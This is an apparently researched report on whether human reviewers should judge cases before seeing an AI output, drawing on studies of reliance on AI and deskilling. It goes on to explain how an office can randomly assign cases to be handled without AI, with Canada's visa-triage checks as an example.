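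Both studies required everyone to complete the same detailed form, whichever order they used. This makes judging first look as if it adds little time, because people in one-step review also had to write out a full answer. In an office where one-step review means reading the AI output and clicking "approve", judging first requires work that the other order skips. The invented office's assumption that judging first takes seven minutes instead of four is much too high for work like the physicians', but it could be about right for an office that now approves with a click.

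### How strongly an AI output pulls on a judgment

Two studies from 2026 help explain why the order matters, though only one of them varied the order. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI's estimates of the share of tumour cells made the experts more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds.

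However, pathologists often need to know whether the share is above or below a threshold, such as the 25% required for one kind of DNA test. By that measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good when it changed an expert's mind. Of 560 aided estimates, 38 followed the AI from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one, and 29 moved from the wrong side to the correct one. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. An office that measures only the average error could miss this kind of harm.

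In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own had 0.55. When experts had ten seconds per image, the weights were 0.48 and 0.50. The experts gave inaccurate AI estimates less weight than accurate ones, but never disregarded them. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) did vary the order, using AI summaries of customer reviews like those on Amazon. The 278 participants rated each of four products three times: after reading the product description, after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and after seeing the other. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or clearly negative.

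A summary moved people's opinion of the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it was shown before the customer reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it was shown after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. There was no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the summaries made anyone's judgment better or worse.

Everyone had recorded an opinion before seeing the summary, but those who had read only the product description were still easy to sway. A recorded judgment seems to offer little protection if the person made it without looking at the evidence. This is a reason to worry about two-step review when reviewers enter a hasty first answer to get to the AI output.

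Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the customer reviews as more helpful although the AI summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5%. An office that wants to know how much its reviewers rely on the AI should therefore compare their answers before and after they see the output, rather than just ask them.

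### Why a better AI makes judging first more costly

When a reviewer and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one of them is right, and the reviewer either keeps their answer or switches to the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer keeps the first answer | Reviewer switches to the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right, AI wrong | correct self-reliance | over-reliance |
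| Reviewer wrong, AI right | incorrect self-reliance | correct AI reliance |

Judging first makes people more likely to stay put. This increases both kinds of self-reliance, the correct and the incorrect. The effect on accuracy is then a matter of arithmetic:

change in accuracy = (share of cases where the AI is wrong × accuracy gained on them) − (share where it is right × accuracy lost on them)

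On the findings with the most reliable answers, judging first raised the veterinary radiologists' accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 when the AI was right. Their AI was right 94% of the time over all findings. At that rate, judging first would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points, and it would break even only if the AI were wrong on a third of the findings. In the meal experiment, the slower designs raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, so they would break even with an AI that was wrong 21% of the time. The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, so the slower designs came out very slightly ahead.

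The measured gains and losses are too uncertain to locate the break-even points precisely. But the calculation shows how a rule that helps with one AI system can do harm with its successor, even if the reviewers behave as before.

Judging first would avoid this trade-off if it made people better at telling right AI outputs from wrong ones, not just less willing to follow any of them. The meal experiment is somewhat encouraging, since people there became much more resistant to wrong suggestions than to right ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The presentation affected how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one.

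*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can reject a lot of correct advice after judging first. The study gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. People got 37% right alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer, only about a third of the improvement they could have made by always following the AI. They were quite sure of their first answers (3.7 out of 5 on average), and each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

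In a second experiment with the same type of puzzle, 100 other people worked either alone or with the AI's answer on the screen from the start. Those who worked alone got 25% right. Those with the AI got between 54% and 61% right, depending on what else the screen showed, which was close to the AI's own 60%. The two experiments used different people and puzzles, so comparing them is not a fair test of whether judging first matters, but the result fits the idea that people are less willing to give up their own answer once they have committed to it.

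### Whether better handling of disagreements recovers the loss

Defenders of two-step review can reply that the problem is what happens after the first judgment, and that an office could do better by sending disagreements to a second reviewer, as *Beyond AI advice* proposes.

We can test the reply on the invented office, whose reviewers make 100 errors in 1,000 cases when they work alone. We vary only the AI's error rate in the table and still assume that the reviewer's and the AI's errors are independent. The last two columns use the rates at which people in *Beyond AI advice* sided with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong.

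| AI error rate | Errors if the AI's answer always stands | Errors if the first reviewer decides disagreements | Errors if a second reviewer decides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 109 | 139 |
| 10% | 100 | 87 | 84 |
| 5% | 50 | 77 | 56 |
| 1% | 10 | 68 | 34 |

When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, letting either the first reviewer or a second reviewer settle disagreements with the AI gives more accurate results than the AI or the reviewers alone. At 5%, using a second reviewer recovers most of the accuracy lost when first reviewers keep their own answers too often, but the office would do slightly better by always accepting the AI's answer. At 1%, a second reviewer makes half as many errors as the first, but more than three times as many as the AI. With a poor AI, the second reviewer is the worse choice, because second reviewers in those data sided with a wrong AI more often than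 first reviewers did.

The table assumes that people would resist a very accurate AI as much as a mediocre one. They might learn to trust the more accurate AI more, although participants in Green and Chen's experiment did not. The rates for reviewers who judge first are also rough, because *Beyond AI advice* could observe people changing their answers in only some of its datasets. For the others, it inferred the changes by comparing people who received AI advice with a separate group who did not.

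Another way to settle disagreements is to give the first reviewer better grounds for changing their mind. The trial by Everett and colleagues comes closest to testing this, because its system showed the physician's and the AI's diagnoses side by side and criticised each one. Physicians revised their answers far more readily than the veterinary radiologists had, and ended up 5 points below the AI, compared with 12 for the radiologists. They still did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps than physicians who had seen the AI's output first. Better handling of disagreements thus recovered part of the loss, and might have recovered more if the AI had not seen the physicians' answers.

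Explanations help only where people can check them. In the visual puzzles of Cohen and colleagues, an explanation shown after the AI's answer made people more confident but no more accurate. The researchers also gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with the AI's answer visible from the start. Written explanations from ChatGPT-5 raised their accuracy from 49% to 73%, above the AI's own 60%. People accepted more of its correct answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones, 48% against 28% without an explanation. A reader can check a written argument line by line and notice where it goes wrong, which is much harder with a description of a visual pattern. Reviewers of contracts or insurance claims may therefore gain more from an explanation at the second step than reviewers of scans, though nobody in this experiment judged first.

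If the AI is much more accurate than the reviewers and they overrule it freely, none of these methods is likely to recover the whole loss. An office can then still collect reviewers' first judgments, for practice and as a record, and ask reviewers to side with the AI unless they can point to something specific it missed.

An office can also measure the effect on its own cases by randomly assigning them to one-step or two-step review. Suppose the invented office can find out the right answers and wants to test whether two-step review raises its error rate from 5% to 7.7%, as the table suggests. It would need about 1,300 cases under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is less than three weeks' work. A difference of one percentage point would take more than 8,000 cases under each rule, or about four months' work.

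## Whether judging first keeps reviewers skilled

Two-step review could be worthwhile even if it left an office's error rate unchanged or slightly higher, provided it kept reviewers able to work alone a year from now. Accuracy on today's cases is a poor measure of that ability, because reviewers can do well with the AI output on the screen without learning anything, and may learn a lot while struggling without it. Psychologists have good reasons to expect that answering first protects skill, but the two experiments that tested the idea most directly found no clear benefit. Both used members of the public, so the question remains open for professionals.

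### Why answering first should help

One reason to expect judging first to keep reviewers skilled is that it gives them retrieval practice. Recalling something from memory strengthens it more than rereading it does. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) notes that such practice can feel harder at the time and still improve later performance. A radiologist who sees a box around a wrist fracture in one-step review only has to recognise the fracture, while in two-step review the radiologist has to remember what such fractures look like and search for one.

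Another is the generation effect, in which people remember an answer better if they produced it than if they read it. But reviewers seldom see the same case twice, so remembering a particular answer is of limited use. They need to maintain or improve their skill at handling new cases, which Trattner treats as a separate and harder requirement.

The AI output can also serve as feedback, which many reviewers otherwise get little of. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. With two-step review, reviewers can compare their answer with the AI's within minutes, and because their first answer is on record, they can't tell themselves that they knew the right one all along.

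### When the AI corrects a reviewer who was right

A reviewer is most likely to learn something new when they and the AI disagree. In the invented office, the AI is wrong on only 5% of all cases, but if its errors and the reviewer's are independent, it is wrong in 45 of the 140 disagreements a week, so nearly a third of its corrections are mistaken. With an AI that was wrong on 1% of cases, only about 8% of the corrections would be mistaken.

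Consistent AI mistakes are more dangerous than scattered ones, which may do little more than slow reviewers' learning. If the AI regularly misses one kind of fracture, reviewers who keep deferring to it may learn to dismiss a sign they used to recognise. Judging first doesn't prevent this. The office can help by telling reviewers the true outcome whenever it becomes known, for example from a biopsy, a repaid loan or a senior colleague's review.

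### Experiments that took the AI away

In the five experiments described here, people practised a task with AI and then took a test without it. None of the experiments required people to answer before seeing the AI's answer, so they show what people lose when an AI does the work for them, but not whether judging first would prevent the loss.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. The news site PsyPost reports that the trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like the ChatGPT of the time, and another with GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only notes and a textbook.

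During practice, students with GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. On the exam, which everyone took without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students who had practiced without AI. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those students, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by the business school where some of the researchers work.

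Lack of practice may not account for the whole 17%. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, students often just asked the chatbot for the answer, and it was right only about half the time. Its method was wrong on 42% of the problems, whereas GPT Tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions. Some students who did badly may therefore have learned a wrong method from the chatbot. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so that part of the harm has probably shrunk, but students can still ask for the answer.

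For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 adults for three experiments. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions for 10 to 15 minutes, with or without GPT-5, and then did three more questions without it. The researchers gave GPT-5 the solutions in advance so that it wouldn't give wrong answers.

| Experiment | Solved, after practice with AI | Solved, after practice without AI | Skipped, after practice with AI | Skipped, after practice without AI |
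|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants could solve three more easily with AI. In the second experiment they used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping also became small enough that it could be due to chance, but it was clear again in the reading experiment.

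Participants faced no penalty for a wrong answer, so those who skipped had decided not to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. In an office, reviewers with the same reluctance might mark more cases "unsure" or pass more of them to a colleague. Nobody knows whether this reluctance would last, because the test began as soon as participants lost access to the AI.

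In the second fractions experiment, 61% of those with access to the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had practised without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with.

Having to ask for the full answer may be enough of an obstacle to prevent much of the loss of skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 British adults practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that explained how to approach each problem and gave the full answer only on request. Fewer than 40% of those with the plain version of the assistant ever asked for a full answer. On a later unaided test, everyone who had used the plain version averaged 62% correct, compared with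 65% for people who had practised without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the study was too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss.

Some participants also got a message after each practice problem describing how much of the work they had left to the assistant and what this meant for their own practice. These participants asked for fewer complete answers and got about 66% right on the test, compared with 60% for others who had the assistant. The evidence is modest because the result is significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance. The messages brought people back roughly to the level of those who had practised without AI, but not above it. Points for using less help reduced use of the assistant but did not improve test scores.

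### Developers and puzzle-solvers

In the experiment closest to office work, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant, GPT-4o, that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives 17%). The gap was large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and the assistant had not made its users significantly faster.

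The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them this skill. This is worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people had used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding or relied on it to find their errors averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Those who asked about concepts or for explanations of the code averaged between 65% and 86%. Two people who had the AI write the code first and then questioned it until they understood had the highest average. Two people are too few to prove much, but their scores suggest that someone can see the answer first and still learn, if they then work to understand it.

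In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 participants to solve puzzles by putting six objects in order from a set of clues. Participants worked first without AI, then for 20 minutes with AI available to most of them, and then without it again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct place of one object and took a fraction of a point off their score. To measure how much of the thinking participants did themselves, the researchers recorded what share of the time on each puzzle they worked alone before asking for help.

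People who spent more time working alone improved more. In the researchers' statistical model, one extra minute alone out of the 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final round. The number of requests for help made no difference once the model allowed for initial ability. This suggests that people can get help and still learn if they try first, which is about the best support for judging first that an experiment without such a rule can give. But people chose when to ask for help, and those who kept trying may learn faster anyway. The researchers did randomise the price of help, but it had weak effects. People with cheap help improved less than people without AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

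### Experiments that varied the order

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) came much closer to testing two-step review. Participants were asked which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. Each idea, such as that avocados are high in fat, came up in three questions: one to measure what people already knew, one with some form of help, and one without help to measure what they had learned.

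In one experiment, the AI gave its answer and an explanation from the start. In another, it gave both after people had chosen a meal, and in a third, it gave only the explanation. Each experiment had different participants and also included questions without AI. On some of these, people learned only whether they had been right, and on others they also got the same explanation the AI gave. The table shows average gains as a share of the improvement that was possible after the first question.

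| What the AI showed | Gain with the AI's help | Later gain without help | Later gain after "right" or "wrong" only | Later gain after "right" or "wrong" and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation from the start | 34% | 21% | 19% | 33% |
| Answer and explanation after the person's own choice | 39% | 12% | 16% | 35% |
| Explanation only | 42% | 34% | 14% | 32% |

People who chose first did better while the AI was helping them, because they changed wrong answers. On the later question, they had learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. Gajos and Mamykina had expected them to learn more.

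The people in the last column also answered first and then read the same explanation, yet they learned nearly three times as much as those who got it from the AI after choosing. They were told whether their answer was correct, while the others saw only a suggestion from a system they had been told was usually but not always right. Gajos and Mamykina think people may have paid less attention to optional advice than to a verdict on their work, or may have accepted or rejected the AI's answer without connecting the explanation to what they knew. Reviewers in two-step review also see only a suggestion unless someone tells them the true outcome.

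Showing only the explanation worked much better. People had to work out which meal it pointed to, and they learned as much as they did from full feedback. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same result. An office could try something similar by having the AI highlight a clause in a contract or a region of a scan without giving its verdict. However, the simulated AI was always right, and people who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from this design than people who don't.

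The main weakness of these experiments is that they were short. The first took a median of six minutes, and the benefits of retrieval practice are supposed to appear later. Trattner reports a study with a longer delay, in which 552 US adults practised judging claims. Some saw the AI's verdict first, some judged first, and some practised without AI. A median of eight days later, 474 of them took a test without AI, and those who had judged first had no clear advantage over those who had seen the verdict first. These two kinds of practice differed in more than the order, and the estimate was uncertain, so the study could have missed a modest effect of order.

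The explanation the AI gives after the reviewer's first answer may matter more than whether the reviewer answers first. Trattner also mentions a 2025 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on recommending exercises. People did better on their own afterwards if the AI had explained why its choice was better than an alternative, rather than only giving reasons for its choice. This suggests that in two-step review, the AI should write an explanation that addresses the reviewer's first answer, after its own answer has been saved.

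### Trainees

The argument for judging first is strongest for people who are still learning the job. *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, a BMJ opinion piece by Nguyen, describes a trainee doctor who sees a confusing patient and asks an AI for the likely diagnoses before writing anything down. Chest pain, for example, has many possible causes. Only 5.1% of some 42.6 million US emergency visits for chest pain ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, and more than half had a cause outside the heart. So the doctor's first task is to think of several explanations and keep them in mind. A trainee who always starts from the AI's list practises comparing and editing explanations but not coming up with them.

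Nguyen calls the result "never-skilling", because the trainee has no earlier skill to lose. Nguyen proposes that the trainee reason first, use the AI to challenge that reasoning, and then decide, but gives no data on whether this works. The experiments suggest that trainees would also need someone to tell them which diagnosis was right. A supervisor who goes over their first answers could do that.

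### Experienced reviewers over months

Much of this may not apply to a radiologist with 20 years' experience. Nearly all the experiments measured whether people learned something new, while an experienced reviewer mainly needs to keep a skill they already have. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's developers had been coding for at least seven years, and this did not protect them. But the quiz covered a library that was new to them, so it didn't test whether they had become worse at the programming they already knew.

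The case for judging first as a way to keep reviewers skilled is that it makes them practice. Skills fade when people stop using them, and a reviewer who handles 100 cases a week under two-step review makes about 5,000 unaided first judgments a year. Gajos and Mamykina's participants encountered each idea once with the AI's help, so their failure to learn is weak evidence about whether thousands of searches would keep an experienced reviewer in practice. The participants also had nothing at stake, and Gajos and Mamykina accept that experts making serious decisions may engage more deeply.

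That argument assumes that reviewers keep making a real effort. Participants in the meal experiment answered as well before seeing the AI's advice as they did on questions without AI, but they didn't know in advance which questions would come with advice. Reviewers under two-step review know they will see the AI's answer every time. After some months, their first judgments could become quick guesses, which would give them little practice. No experiment has followed people long enough to find out whether this happens.

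The longer studies don't isolate the effect of judging before seeing the AI output. Trattner cites one by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months and estimated that their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell after they took up AI. For doctors, Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't show how large or lasting the harm is. In the main field study of lost skill, doctors saw the AI's markings while performing colonoscopies. Sánchez includes forming one's own hypotheses first in sensible reliance on AI, but presents this as a framework, not a finding.

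*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the gap persists. Experiments can measure whether people gain skill, but only on a small scale. Data from everyday use of AI systems cover far more people but don't show whether those people are gaining skill.

### What a workplace test would need

An office can compare the accuracy of one-step and two-step review by randomly assigning cases to each. To compare their effects on skill, it has to randomly assign reviewers instead, because reviewers carry whatever skill they gain or lose on one case into the next. It also has to keep each reviewer on the same method for months and test everyone without AI at the start and the end. Comparing the two-step group with a third group that works entirely without AI would show how much skill two-step review fails to preserve.

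A small employer would struggle to test on its own whether judging first keeps reviewers skilled. Suppose that after a year the invented office's reviewers make errors on 15% of unaided cases under one-step review and still only 10% under two-step review. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the office would need nearly 700 test cases in each group, or about 140 for each of the five reviewers in that group. That would be enough only if the reviewers were equally good to begin with. With five people in a group, one unusually strong or weak reviewer could hide the effect or create a false one, so several offices would have to run the test together.

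A single office can at least track the accuracy of its reviewers' first answers from month to month. If accuracy falls, the reviewers may be losing skill, or they may be putting less effort into answers they expect the AI to correct. To tell which, the office needs some cases where no AI output will follow the first answer.

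## How to assign some cases at random to be handled without AI

A quota of cases handled without AI can help explain why some reviewers do badly on their first answers in two-step review, which they give before seeing the AI output. If they do well on the quota cases, they are probably not trying very hard on the first answers. If they do badly on the quota cases too, they have more likely lost skill.

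A computer should draw the unaided cases at random, because reviewers who choose their own may favour the easy ones. Suppose half of the invented office's cases are easy and half are hard. Working alone, reviewers get 4% of the easy cases and 16% of the hard ones wrong. With AI, they get 2% and 8% wrong. These rates average to the office's usual 10% without AI and 5% with it. If reviewers fill a weekly quota of 100 unaided cases with easy ones, their error rate will be 4% on those cases and 5.3% on the rest. The office would conclude that reviewers do better without AI, although the AI halves their errors. The reviewers would also get no unaided practice on hard cases. A manager who assigns only the cases that the AI finds difficult would bias the comparison the other way, making the AI look more helpful than it is.

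### Which cases can go into the draw

The office first decides which cases a reviewer may safely handle without AI. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, discuss a similar choice in medicine, where some patients' doctors would not receive a computer's risk score. One model they consider, SPARRA, estimates how likely people in Scotland are to need emergency hospital admission within a year. A GP has time to act and plenty of other information, so withholding the score would probably do little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, which can kill quickly. Chislett and colleagues say withholding its alerts would grossly violate research ethics, even with consent.

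An office can apply the same reasoning by excluding any case in which a wrong decision could do serious harm before someone corrects it. It should write down the exclusions in advance and base them on facts in the file. If it uses the AI's risk score instead, the AI's output will determine which cases people practise on. Reviewers may still have to handle the excluded kinds of case when the AI is down, so they need to practise on old cases of those kinds with known answers.

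New staff may need a different rule. Singh and colleagues mention institutions that require people to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to the AI.

### Case, day or room

The computer can randomly select single cases, whole days or rooms to be handled without AI. Selecting single cases gives the fairest comparison, because the same reviewer handles cases with and without AI on the same day. But the software must then be able to switch off the AI output for one case at a time, and reviewers have to keep alternating between working with and without AI.

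Choosing whole days at random suits work in which the AI is part of the equipment, as in colonoscopy, and it lets reviewers get used to working without the AI. Schedulers should not learn which days were chosen until bookings have closed, or they may move difficult patients to the days with AI. The office also needs more cases for a reliable comparison than if it assigned cases individually, because cases from the same day tend to resemble one another. Statisticians multiply the number needed under individual assignment by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in a day and *r* is the correlation between them. With 20 cases a day and a correlation of only 0.05, the office needs nearly twice as many.

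Rooms are the simplest to equip, but each may have its own staff and kind of patient. If one room never has AI, the office cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the room, and only that room's staff practice working without AI. Picking the room at random each week reduces both problems.

### Drawing separately for each reviewer

A 10% draw from the invented office's 1,000 weekly cases gives each of the ten reviewers ten unaided cases on average. But if the computer draws from all the cases together, one reviewer will typically get about six in a week and another about 14. Drawing separately from each reviewer's cases avoids this. Since cases arrive through the week, the computer can pick two at random from every 20 that a reviewer receives. Reviewers who keep count may work out when the next unaided case is due. The office can prevent that by giving each case its own 10% chance,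 but the reviewers' totals will then be somewhat uneven.

The computer should select a case to be handled without AI only after a reviewer has received it, and the reviewer should not be able to hand it back. Otherwise the difficult unaided cases may end up with whoever is least able to refuse them.

The 10% figure is only an example. In a simulation reported in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), each additional 10% of unaided work preserved more skill than the previous 10%, so a small quota may achieve little.

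### Setting a higher rate for rare cases

Few of a reviewer's ten unaided cases a week will be of any one rare type. If a type makes up 2% of the work, each reviewer handles two such cases a week and decides one unaided about every five weeks. Over ten weeks, a reviewer handles 20 cases of this type, and the chance that none of them is selected for unaided review is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. In an office of ten reviewers, about one will therefore go ten weeks without deciding such a case alone.

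The office can instead set a separate rate for each type that matters:

draw rate = unaided cases wanted per reviewer per week ÷ cases of that type per reviewer per week

To give each reviewer one unaided case of the 2% type every two weeks, the office needs to withhold AI from 25% of those cases (0.5 ÷ 2). The table applies the same target to other types.

| Share of all work | Cases per reviewer per week | Average wait for an unaided case at a 10% draw | Draw rate for one every two weeks |
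|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 week | 5% |
| 2% | 2 | 5 weeks | 25% |
| 1% | 1 | 10 weeks | 50% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 20 weeks | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 100 weeks | not possible |

For types as rare as the one in the last row, reviewers need old cases with known answers, because even if every new case were handled without AI, each reviewer would get only one every ten weeks. An office may also prefer old cases for the 0.5% type, since handling every new case without AI would leave no aided cases to compare with the unaided ones.

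At a 25% rate, the office draws five cases a week of the type that makes up 2% of cases, instead of two. It can keep the total at 100 by drawing 95 of the other 980 cases, a rate of 9.7%. The unaided cases then overrepresent the rare type, so the office has to correct for this when it calculates an overall error rate. If reviewers working alone get 40% of the rare type and 10% of the rest wrong, their error rate on the unaided cases will be 11.5%, but weighting each type by its share of all cases gives an overall rate of 10.6%.

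This method works only if someone can recognise the type before the review, for example from the product or the reason for referral. It would not work for a rare kind of fraud that the reviewer is supposed to discover. Even if the office could draw more of those cases, reviewers could infer that an unaided case was more likely to involve that fraud. At the rates above, 5% of unaided cases would be of the rare type, compared with 1.7% of aided ones.

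### From hiding the AI output to giving feedback

When the computer selects a case to be handled without AI, the screen labels it as unaided and hides the AI output and any hints of it. The AI should still analyse the case in the background, and the software should save its answer for later comparison. Some offices will want a button that reveals the output in an emergency. They should log each use and still count the case as unaided. Dropping those cases will remove the hardest ones from the comparison and make reviewers look better at working alone than they are.

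The reviewer then signs a complete decision without AI. This decision is final for the reviewer, unlike the first answer in two-step review, which is a draft the reviewer expects to revisit. The office can still hold back the letter, payment or report until it has run the later AI check.

For that check, software compares the signed decision with the saved AI output. If they agree, the decision takes effect. If they differ, the office can return the case to the same reviewer, which is quick, or send it to a second reviewer, which is slower but safer. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the AI output or the first reviewer's decision.

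Running the check immediately protects the customer best, but reviewers may start to rely on it, as they may in two-step review. A check at the end of the day is less tempting to rely on and still comes before most letters go out. In colonoscopy, even a same-day check may come too late, because software could analyse a recording, but removing a missed growth would take a second procedure.

Finally, as in two-step review, someone should tell reviewers the true answer whenever it becomes known. A senior colleague should also check a few cases on which the reviewer and the AI agreed, to catch any mistakes they share. An office should be slow to judge a reviewer on one month's results, because someone with a true error rate of 10% could easily make anywhere from one to eight errors in a month of 40 unaided cases.

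### Canada's checks on its visa tools

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has officers assess a random share of cases without the computer's answer. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes how this worked in a pilot that began in 2018 with online applications from China and India. Rules written by officers first picked out complex files. A second set of rules, which the department developed with machine learning, sorted the rest into three tiers. In the simplest tier, the tool approved the applicant's eligibility for a visa. An officer then checked admissibility, which covers matters such as criminal records, and made the final decision. In the other two tiers, officers decided both eligibility and admissibility.

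Each day, the department sent 10% of the files in the simplest tier to officers who assessed eligibility themselves, unaware that the tool had already approved it. The department then compared the officers' decisions with the tool's. The tool met the department's target of 99% agreement from the start of the pilot to February 2020. On the other 90% of these files, officers were told not to revisit eligibility unless new information came up. Nalbandian feared this instruction would encourage complacency.

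The rate may have changed since. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says only that "a certain percentage" of the files the tool approves go to full human review. IRCC trained the tool on applications that officers had approved between 2015 and 2017. It may have learned the officers' mistakes, so 99% agreement doesn't mean that it is right 99% of the time.

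Another of the department's checks, on a tool for work permits under the International Experience Canada programme, comes closer to protecting officers' judgment. The tool uses fixed rules and no AI. According to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, the department planned to have staff assess a random sample of applications by hand twice a week, partly so that officers would not rely too much on the tool. The department also left the tool's rules out of the officers' manual.

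These schemes exist to check the tools and how officers use them, and any practice officers get is a by-product. To maintain skill, the department would have to draw files for each officer, track their accuracy and tell them about their mistakes. It would also have to reconsider which files it draws, because nearly all the files in the simplest tier deserve approval and so offer little practice at spotting an ineligible applicant. Officers already get that practice on the harder files. But they could lose their sense of what an ordinary application looks like, which the random sample may help to preserve.

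Reviewers who normally see the AI output will notice when it is missing, so an office cannot hide from them that a case is unaided. In two-step review, it can come close by sometimes withholding the output, without warning, after the reviewer's first answer. Results on those cases would show how well reviewers do with their everyday effort, while results on announced unaided cases show what they can do when they know the decision is theirs alone.

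### Patients whose doctors don't get a risk score

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding risk scores from some patients' doctors for a different reason, which is to retrain the model only on those patients' records. When doctors act on a score, they change the outcomes it predicts. If they give statins to patients with high scores, for example, fewer of those patients will have heart attacks, and a model retrained on their records will underestimate the risk for similar patients.

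Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. A risk score helps doctors decide which women should take aspirin to prevent it. Women in the hold-out group would receive the best available care without the score. If the group is too small, the updated score will be inaccurate, and if it is too large, many women will miss the benefit of the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, choosing the right group size can keep the total harm from these two problems from growing faster than the two-thirds power of the population. With eight times as many patients, the total harm would then be about four times as great, or half as much per patient.

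Chislett and colleagues say hold-out groups are not yet standard. They add that a group chosen at random can also show whether a score improves care. A trial in Wales tested this for a score that predicts emergency admissions by introducing the score in stages, in random order.

Retraining a model requires enough patients handled without AI, and they must represent the population well, but it matters little which doctors treat them. If a health service picks whole hospitals at random to work without AI, the doctors there will get all the unaided practice. To maintain every doctor's skill, the service would have to pick some of each doctor's patients at random, ask the doctor to record a risk estimate for each one, and later tell the doctor what happened. The number of unaided cases would then have to grow with the number of doctors, so a larger service could not use a smaller share of its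 patients, as it can when retraining a model.

### Fairness and consent

A random draw gives everyone in the same category an equal chance of an unaided decision. Drawing whole hospitals is less fair because it leads to what Chislett and colleagues call "postcode lotteries of care". Drawing rare cases at a higher rate also puts more of the burden on the people who have them. In the invented office, a customer whose case is of the rare 2% type is more than twice as likely as others to get an unaided decision. The office should check whether these customers mostly belong to a disadvantaged group.

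Unaided decisions may also take longer. IRCC says that its visa tool makes the eligibility assessment of simple files 87% faster. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2023) found that the department had not moved resources to keep processing times roughly equal for applications assessed by a tool and by an officer. A similar delay could affect anyone whose case the computer draws, though the finding was not about the random checks. An office can avoid this delay by giving those cases priority.

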